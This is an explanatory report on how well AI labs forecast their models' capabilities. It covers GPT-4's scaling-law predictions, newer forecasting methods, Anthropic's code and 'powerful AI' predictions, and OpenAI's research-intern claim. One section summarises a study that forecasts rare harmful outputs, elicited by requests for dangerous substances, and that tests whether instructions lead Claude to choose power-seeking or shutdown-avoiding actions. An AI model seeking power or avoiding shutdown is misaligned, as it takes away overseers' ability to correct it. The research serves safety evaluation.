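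Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecast, so a forecaster who knows something that group doesn't will score better by ignoring it. This is a particular problem for AI labs. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. That doesn't work for confidential results from an unreleased model, which outsiders can't find however many of them look. Lab staff would score best by forecasting as if they had never seen their own data, even though that data is the main reason to ask them.

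## Predicting GPT-4's performance before it was trained

Labs make their most precise forecasts about models they are about to train, but they seldom publish these forecasts. The best documented case is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes how the company used small models to predict GPT-4's loss, which is its error in predicting text, and how often it would write working computer programs. OpenAI then compared both predictions with the finished model's results.

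OpenAI made these predictions because it would have been too expensive to tune GPT-4 the way developers tune small models, by training it several times with different settings. OpenAI therefore developed training methods that behaved predictably at every size. If GPT-4's loss had missed the prediction, that would have been a sign that something had gone wrong in the large run.

### The loss forecast

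OpenAI fitted a curve of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so the term aC^b shrinks as compute grows, and b determines how quickly. The constant a is that term's value at one unit of compute. The last term, c, is the "irreducible" loss, which remains however much compute the developer adds, because even a perfect predictor can't be sure which of several suitable words a writer will choose next.

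To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, let C be a fraction of the final run's compute, with a = 0.3, b = −0.1 and c = 0.6.

| Share of the final run's compute | aC^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1.79 |
| 1/100,000 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 1 (the final run) | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The developer measures the losses in the first three rows, finds the values of a, b and c that fit them, and calculates the fourth loss. Without c, a plain power law drawn through the first and third rows gives a final loss of 0.77, which is 0.13 too low. That error is larger than the 0.08 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the scale that OpenAI later published.

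OpenAI trained its small models by the same methods as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, not before, but used no partial results. OpenAI reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" but gives no figure for the error and no range around the prediction. Labs that do publish ranges may make them too narrow. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that standard confidence intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when the curve extends beyond the data.

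An open project called Marin has since repeated the exercise with a family of models named Delphi. According to the model card for marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast of its largest model's final loss in advance and came within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute for the fit than for the run itself. GPT-4's loss was about 8% lower than GPT-3.5's, so an error of 0.2% is small. Marin extrapolated over a much shorter distance than OpenAI did, but anyone can check its result because the data, code and models are public.

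### The coding forecast

Loss says little about what a model can be used for. OpenAI therefore also predicted results on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. For each problem it took the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that worked. It then averaged the logarithms of the pass rates over a group of problems and fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^−k

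where α and k are positive constants. If two problems have pass rates of 1% and 25%, averaging the logarithms gives a typical rate of 5%, well below the ordinary average of 13%, so hard problems count heavily. If k were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the left-hand side, and a typical pass rate of 25% would rise to 50%.

A problem that a small model never solves can't go into the fit, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI registered predictions for it based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI shows in a graph, was very accurate. OpenAI says the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on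 the easiest problems.

OpenAI doesn't explain the miss. One possible reason is that the formula has no equivalent of c, so the predicted pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows. Even a strong model may sometimes fail an easy problem, for instance because the instructions are ambiguous, and such failures affect the forecast's accuracy most where the formula predicts near-perfect results. This error is fairly harmless, but the missing 15 problems are a more serious gap for safety, since a new and possibly dangerous ability would first appear on tasks that smaller models can't do at all.

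### A trend that reversed

GPT-4 also broke a trend found by the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. Someone who accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $5 has made a mistake, even if they happen to win. But the prompt starts with several solved examples in which the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so a model could match all of the answers by looking only at the result.

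Accuracy fell as models grew, probably because the larger ones were better at picking up the misleading pattern from the examples. GPT-4 did far better than any of them. A forecaster who extrapolated from the smaller models would have predicted a further fall.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists other abilities that emerge suddenly, get worse, or get worse and then recover as models grow. OpenAI cited the Hindsight Neglect task as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs.

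### From loss to useful abilities

Loss is easier to predict than abilities largely because it is an average over a huge number of small predictions, and even a weak model gets partial credit on each. Most benchmarks give credit only for a complete, correct answer. Suppose an answer takes 20 independent steps. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will answer correctly less than 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds about 1% of the time, at 90% about 12%, and at 95% about 36%. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like no progress followed by a sudden jump. If a developer's small models all score about zero, there is no trend from which to predict a larger model's score.

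The average can also hide differences in performance on a particular task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform substantially differently on tasks. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, loss does correspond to capability as long as developers keep the pretraining data the same, even if they change the model's design. But developers often change the data to improve the model.

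Early tests of how well loss predicts benchmark scores gave poor results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that scores, after a mathematical transformation, closely followed the expected linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

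In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested a close variant of OpenAI's coding formula on Pythia, a family of open models, using 128 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They fitted the formula to progressively larger models, each time predicting the result of the model trained with the most compute. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at about 10% of the negative log pass rate. For a true pass rate of 10%, that means a prediction between 8% and 13%.

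OpenAI extrapolated ten times further than that. It may have succeeded because it had a more consistent set of small models, or because it chose problems that all of those models could sometimes solve. Outsiders would need OpenAI's private data to tell which.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford (2026) found a way to measure progress in models that score near zero on a benchmark. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, they made benchmarks easier by adjustable amounts, for example by showing a model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. Without hints, the Delphi models scored near zero on GSM8K until their training compute reached 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

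Extra help turned out to have much the same effect as extra compute. The group could therefore fit one S-shaped curve to both, with the score depending on the sum

β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃

where H is the amount of help and the βs are fitted constants. To forecast a large model's score on the real benchmark, they put in its compute and set H to zero. Using only models with a thousandth of the compute or less, they predicted the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Over several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

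The most accurate version of the method, in which a stronger model helps choose each word, needed several training runs for most model sizes. With one run per size, its average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. All versions also need problems with known solutions, which are scarce near the limit of what models can do.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the histories of many open models to predict how a new model's scores will develop. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

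These methods are clearly better than those of a few years ago. But the studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly predicted the scores of models that already existed, so the researchers could see the actual scores while refining their methods. Registered predictions, such as OpenAI's and Marin's, are a harder test, but very few exist.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Labs also need to forecast how a model will behave once it has many users. A test of 1,000 requests can easily miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests, but deployed models handle billions of requests a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate the risk of such failures before they occur (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

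The method starts with a request's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model gives a harmful answer each time it receives that request. If the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000, the probability is 0.01%. A tester who tried the request once would almost certainly record it as safe.

The next step is to look at the most dangerous requests in the test. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that −log p will often follow a power law in n. Suppose, for example, that p is one in a million for the worst request in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, p will be about 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fitted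 this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in each test set.

To check the forecasts, researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split these requests into small test sets and much larger sets that represented real use. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

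Across all the settings tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the worst, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous here because they make a developer overconfident about releasing a model.

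The method had a smaller advantage in a second experiment, on whether different developer instructions would lead Claude to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the test set has made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases, the method's error was 14 points and the baseline's was 18.

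The held-out requests came from the same source as the test requests, and the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. The results are good evidence that developers can forecast the effect of more requests of the same kind, but they don't show how well the method would work against real attackers, who change their requests when the first ones fail.

### When the recipe changes

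Forecasts from scaling laws apply when the developer trains the large model the same way as the small ones. A better training recipe lowers the loss at every level of compute. In the invented example with a final loss of 0.90, a recipe that needed a tenth as much compute for the same result would lower the loss to 0.84 with no extra compute. A lab that has already found the new recipe can fit a new curve before its next big run, but a forecast for models two years away depends on recipes nobody has invented yet.

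In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in models' capabilities, although compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Measures of "effective compute" try to account for this by counting better algorithms as if they were additional compute. If Kaplan is right, even a precise scaling law covers only the smaller part of the growth in capabilities that a long-range forecast has to predict.

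Pretraining also accounts for less of a model's ability than it once did. When OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after the later training that made it a helpful assistant, the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so forecasting the pretrained model's performance came close to forecasting the product's. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 149 for o3 and 127 for GPT-4o. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, and even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would not have predicted it.

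New training recipes have mattered more for some abilities than for others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest benchmark scores that post-training can achieve for a given amount of pretraining compute. These limits were mostly stable across model generations but kept rising in mathematical reasoning, so forecasts based on compute alone would have been too low for mathematics.

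### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check little of OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety, and its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It published neither the fitted constants nor the internal code on which it measured loss. It released the forecast and the outcome on the same day, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the forecast came first. Outsiders also can't tell how many other predictions the company made. OpenAI says it predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, and an unpublished failure would make its record look better than it is.

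Outsiders can still test the method on open models, as Schaeffer and colleagues did. Marin's result makes OpenAI's claim about predicting loss quite believable. OpenAI's claim about predicting coding performance has less independent support, since forecasts of benchmark scores often fail.

Checking how much of a lab's progress comes from algorithms is even harder. Epoch AI estimates this by using public benchmark scores and estimates of training compute to calculate how much of the improvement the additional compute can explain. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. This doesn't affect the estimated growth in compute if the estimates are too high by the same factor every year, but if the error has increased over time, outsiders have credited compute with gains that came from better algorithms.

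The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 help only a little. OpenAI's shows loss by date, so its recent acceleration could reflect more compute, better algorithms or both. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, which helps explain why labs seldom release such data. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists other problems that Pachocki recognised, including that loss is difficult to compare between labs and that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. That minimum is the c in OpenAI's formula, so outsiders have to guess it to extend the published curve.

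## Anthropic's predictions about AI-written code and "powerful AI"

Lab leaders' public predictions are usually much less precise than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. Anthropic made two well-known ones in March 2025. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and the company told the White House that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026. The deadline for the code prediction has passed, while the "powerful AI" prediction has about seven months left on a generous reading.

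### Ninety percent of the code

The code prediction comes from *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still decide what a program was for and how to design it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that people often overlook the word "may" and misinterpret the twelve-month part as a firm prediction.

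Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, but he didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. If he meant all code, he was far off. Six months after the interview, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share would have to be more than double Claude's higher estimate for the prediction to be right.

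By mid-2026 even this reading had become more plausible. Anthropic reported in June that GitHub, the site where developers build much of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026. If people made about a billion of the 2026 commits and AI agents made the rest, agents would account for 93% of them. But a commit can be one line or thousands, so this is only a rough indication of the share of code written by AI.

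Redwood Research judged the prediction as a claim about code at Anthropic, which it considered the charitable reading. AI's share of that code depends on what counts as code. Including the many AI-written scripts that someone runs once and throws away raises the share. Counting only the lines that engineers merge into the company's shared codebase gives a lower but more meaningful figure.

The latest figure, 90%, comes from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, reported it the day after the first filing, on 26 October. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes it from the amended version of 2 November.

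| Date | What counts as code | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Merged lines | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Merged lines | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Any useful code, including one-off scripts | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| May 2026 | Merged lines | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Code contributions | More than 90% | Europa Press |

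Companies are liable for false statements in such filings, so the September figure is more trustworthy than a remark in an interview. Redwood Research had asked Anthropic to publish the number in an official document and explain exactly how it was counted. "Code contributions" may not mean quite the same thing as merged lines.

Measured by merged lines at Anthropic, Amodei's prediction was wrong when it fell due, because Claude's share was roughly half. If contributions and merged lines are comparable, the prediction came true no later than September 2026, 18 months after he made it. His outer limit was six months, so the pace multiplier is at least one third. The share may have reached 90% earlier, because Anthropic's count misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes automatically generated code that no person wrote. If one-off scripts count, the prediction may have come true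 roughly on time, but the only evidence is an outsider's guess. If Amodei meant only that some teams would reach 90%, he was right, although Redwood Research believed that those teams were a minority.

The twelve-month part of the prediction is harder to call wrong. In May 2026, two months after that deadline, the AI-written share of merged lines was above 80%. That is less than "essentially all", but the prediction was only that this "may" happen.

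To estimate how badly the prediction had missed, Redwood Research read "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half, which implies roughly a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of failure. It estimated that its own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability he did, or just over 70%. In October 2025, Redwood thought that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months in total. That was much closer than Amodei's estimate but may still have been slightly early, since Anthropic was reporting "more than 80%" after 14 months.

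Amodei didn't admit that his prediction had failed. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range in which the prediction could be either right or wrong. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams", but journalists reported the first version. Redwood Research concluded that people should put little trust in his off-the-cuff statements but should still believe precise claims in Anthropic's official documents.

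The share of code is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Anthropic says its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and contributed more than 45 times as much in the third. If they had typed as much as in 2024 and Claude had written the rest, Claude's share would have been 88% (7/8) in the second quarter and about 98% in the third. Claude could therefore have reached the reported shares without replacing any human typing.

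In practice, AI has replaced a lot of coding by hand. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by January the head of Anthropic's coding tool hadn't written any code for more than two months. But much of the additional code may have little value. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such claims, marks Amodei's prediction false "in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure.

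### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Redwood Research compared several versions of Anthropic's prediction about powerful AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In its March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post about the submission was firmer, stating that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It cited the essay for this, although the essay makes no such claim.

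Anthropic described powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. The essay adds that there would be enough computing power to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

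Nobody has a test for whether a model is as clever as a Nobel Prize winner, so Redwood Research asked what work such a system could do. It settled on three conditions:

- AI can do all or virtually all of AI research and development, at least as fast as people would.
- In most relevant scientific fields, AI can do virtually all the remote research work at any given company or laboratory.
- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

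Redwood Research would count the prediction as clearly wrong if AI was obviously incapable of any of this by the start of July 2027. AI research should be the easiest condition to judge, at least for people inside the labs, because the labs will automate their own work as soon as they can, while other employers may take longer to adopt even a capable system.

In autumn 2025 Redwood Research put the chance that Anthropic's prediction would come true at about 6%. It worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to find what would have to happen first. AI would have to make engineers at the labs almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. It would have to do virtually all research engineering by December and virtually all AI research by February. METR's time-horizon trend implied much slower progress, with AI succeeding half the time on tasks that take people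 16 hours by the end of 2026. Redwood Research expected worse results on the messier work inside AI companies. It also estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because research depends on more than engineering.

Redwood Research saw some merit in the counterargument that AI had gone from barely able to do software engineering on its own to fairly good at it in the eighteen months before late 2025, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate the job. It also considered the time-horizon trend too short to rely on heavily. It therefore allowed a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

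Progress since then has been faster than Redwood Research expected but slower than the prediction required. By June 2026, METR had found that one Claude model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, about half a year ahead of the trend. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI by 1.6 times in April. The backward timeline required 1.8 times by March, while Redwood Research had forecast 1.75 times by December. Progress has fallen much further short of the timeline's later steps. In September, when the timeline required AI to be close to automating research engineering, Anthropic's figure for the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26%, as Campbell reported.

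AI's record on the four properties is mixed. In mathematics, it has reached the level Anthropic described. Models now produce major new results, and proving unsolved theorems was one of Amodei's examples. The claim that AI has reached this level in "most disciplines" is much harder to defend. In April, Redwood Research thought AI had made little progress on conceptually tricky work and on tasks whose results are very hard to verify. In June, Anthropic reported that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

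The interface requirement was a weak test because in October 2024, before making the prediction, Anthropic had released a model that could operate a mouse and keyboard. The essay's requirement is a much harder test, since it calls for more skill than the most capable humans have. There is no good evidence that AI passes it across all digital work.

AI can now work alone for long periods when it can easily check its progress. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Redwood Research guessed that, on a random sample of engineering tasks at Anthropic weighted by value, AI matched an engineer who knew the code on tasks of up to about five hours. So AI meets this requirement for some kinds of work, but not reliably across the full range of an engineer's work.

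The physical requirement is worded so loosely that an AI might meet it by ordering laboratory supplies online. If Anthropic meant skilled robots, it still considered them a future development in June, when it wrote that robotics might quickly follow AI that improves itself.

AI doesn't yet clearly meet any of Redwood Research's three conditions. Anthropic wrote in June that "we are not there yet" on AI that builds its own successor, and people were still directing the work in November. If AI still needs people to direct AI research, it is unlikely to run most other laboratories' research without them. The prediction will therefore probably fail, although progress has been fast enough that the original 6% estimate may have been too low. Redwood Research had said that even if everything in the fast timeline happened through June 2026, it would raise its estimate only to about 15%.

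Anthropic has stopped repeating the prediction's date rather than withdrawing the prediction. When it launched the Institute in March 2026, it wrote that the kind of AI described in Amodei's essay was "coming far sooner than many think". In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". With a two-year margin, the prediction of "early 2027" would still count as correct if the technology arrived as late as early 2029.

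Anthropic's more recent statements concern a lower threshold from its safety policy, "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. In the amended filing, it said it might be about to reach this threshold, and a week later it said it had. Both statements relied on what it expected of future models. The threshold concerns the pace of research, so Anthropic can meet it while people are still in charge. Europa Press also quotes the company as saying it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build new generations of models without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible.

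### The missing probabilities

The Institute's prediction of "far more dramatic progress" within two years is even vaguer than Amodei's code prediction, which can at least be checked under each of its possible readings. The Institute's prediction has a deadline, March 2028, but no quantity to check, and almost any year of new models could pass for dramatic. Anthropic could have given, say, a 70% chance that Claude would lead 80% of its AI research by then, using the measure it published in September.

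The prediction about powerful AI has dates and a description but no probability. Redwood Research used 50%, a compromise between "we expect" and "could", which it took to suggest a probability above 25%. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) for several readings of the prediction, with 70% as an example of what "we expect" might mean.

| Forecast | Score if powerful AI arrives in time | Score if it doesn't |
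|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if "could" meant 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Anthropic, at 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Anthropic, if "we expect" meant 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Redwood Research, at 6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |

Anthropic can cite the words "we expect" and claim a score of 0.09 if powerful AI arrives, or cite "could" and claim 0.06 if it doesn't. A forecaster who commits to one number can't guarantee a score better than 0.25, so leaving the number out can make a forecaster look better than one who honestly states it. Without a number, readers also can't tell afterwards whether the forecast was a confident claim or a warning about a 30% chance.

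The vagueness of Anthropic's forecast also limits what outsiders can learn from the outcome. Redwood Research gave a 94% probability that powerful AI would not arrive in time. That is nearly twice the probability Anthropic gave to a miss if it meant that arrival was 50% likely, but only 1.25 times as much if it meant 25%. In the second case, a miss would be almost no evidence about whose judgement was better. Arrival in time would be much stronger evidence, since a 50% forecast would have given it about eight times the probability that Redwood Research did.

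One defence of these statements is that they are warnings, which can be worth giving even if the event is unlikely. A precaution makes sense when the chance of harm is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If it costs 2% of that loss, it is worth taking whether the chance of harm is 6% or 50%. Redwood Research called its own 6% estimate "very concerning" and thinks society is badly underprepared.

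This defence suits the White House submission, which used the word "could" and gave officials time to prepare. It is much less convincing for the code prediction, because Amodei said he thought AI would reach the predicted level. He also later insisted that the prediction was "absolutely true", which he would have had no reason to do if he had only been warning of a 30% chance.

Anthropic also presents the same expectation to investors as a business opportunity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the October filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and made "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core business plan. The amended filing did warn that a sudden acceleration could be a considerable safety risk, and that Anthropic might not detect one until after it happened. The warning and the business plan both depend on AI research speeding up, so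 readers can't tell from the prediction alone whether it serves to warn of danger or to attract investors.

Even a sincere warning is more useful if it includes a probability. A government that believed in a 6% chance might pay for better tests and emergency plans, while a 50% chance could justify much more expensive measures. Redwood Research worried that criticism like its own would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and said it would make a particular effort to praise those who did. It asked Anthropic for forecasts 3 to 12 months ahead with clear criteria, for example about which software tasks AI would be able to do alone.

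## OpenAI's "research intern" by September 2026

OpenAI has made a public statement of about the range Redwood Research asked for, but without the clear criteria Redwood also wanted. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said the company aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the first goal. Whether it had depends on what counts as an intern, which OpenAI seems to have defined only when it announced success.

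### From the goal to the announcement

Reporters disagreed about how to describe OpenAI's statement. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, wrote that OpenAI was "tracking toward" the intern internally, while a writer at The Information called it a "very specific prediction". Altman described the 2028 date as "our goal", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. A company can set a goal it has a one-in-five chance of reaching, but it wouldn't normally say it was on track to reach it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have given a probability, so the intern is best treated as a target.

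The early descriptions of the intern were vague. Pachocki presented the roadmap on the livestream. The Decoder reported that the intern was meant to speed up human research significantly, while the 2028 system would run research projects on its own. S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026), a secondhand account from the following March, describes the intern as independently tackling specific problems from start to finish. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a test or a required success rate before the deadline.

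In September OpenAI defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This version is more specific about task length, but it doesn't require the system to speed anyone up or, unlike the S5 Labs account, to work independently. The word "can" also leaves the success rate open, so an agent that finishes one in ten three-day tasks would arguably qualify.

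The definition still fairly describes what human interns do, since they usually work on a defined project under supervision. OpenAI may have meant this all along. But as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out, OpenAI judged its own success using its own definition and measurements.

### How much researchers use the agents

Much of OpenAI's evidence is about activity. In January the typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarise a second set of figures, which OpenAI published in November.

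| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily agent use, median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The dollar figures value the agents' use at the list prices OpenAI charges customers, not at the company's own costs. They rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if the work stays the same. Runtime can also rise without any useful work, because an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total. According to the methods appendix, the figures cover most but not all use of agents, and "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

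OpenAI also reported that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. It acknowledged that its computing power had grown significantly over the same period. That growth would probably have led researchers to run more experiments even without agents.

Researchers' use of human technical support is a humbler measure but a more persuasive one. They posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels. Attendance also fell at several teams' technical office hours, and one team dropped its sessions to work on other improvements. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where requests rose to make up for the drop. People would presumably have kept asking their colleagues if the agents' answers hadn't worked.

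### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI measured the agents' ability by having an AI system read records of researchers' sessions with them, judge whether each task succeeded and estimate how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably biases the sample towards work that is easy to check.

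The November figures count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so their results can't be combined into one series.

These rates allow a rough check of the "few days" in OpenAI's definition. If three and six hours are typical of the two ranges, doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.46. If that trend continued, agents would finish a task of three working days (24 hours) without help about 18% of the time. They would succeed half the time on tasks of about 2.4 hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for a Claude model in June. Two points are a weak basis for extrapolation, and METR's tasks are tidier than a researcher's daily work. Researchers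 may also step in to save time on tasks the agent would have finished alone. Still, the figures suggest that "under human direction" is a large part of how OpenAI met its definition.

The rise since March may overstate the agents' improvement, because researchers also learned which tasks to give them. OpenAI reported that agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users, a complex kind of engineering. If a team that delegated only this coding work switched two-fifths of its requests to monitoring, its success rate would rise from 25% to about 47% with no improvement in the agents. The rise could also understate the improvement, because OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

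OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to have the agents. The median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that a person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them (1 ÷ 0.6). The question was hypothetical and respondents' answers had no consequences for them, but it was about the value of the work rather than its volume. In separate interviews, researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgement about research.

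Better models would be the most direct sign that the agents help. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, but Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted it by model release date, so the work behind the first of the faster gains came even earlier. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The agents are therefore very unlikely to have started the acceleration, though they may have helped sustain it. In the November interviews, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

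### Outside tests of AI research

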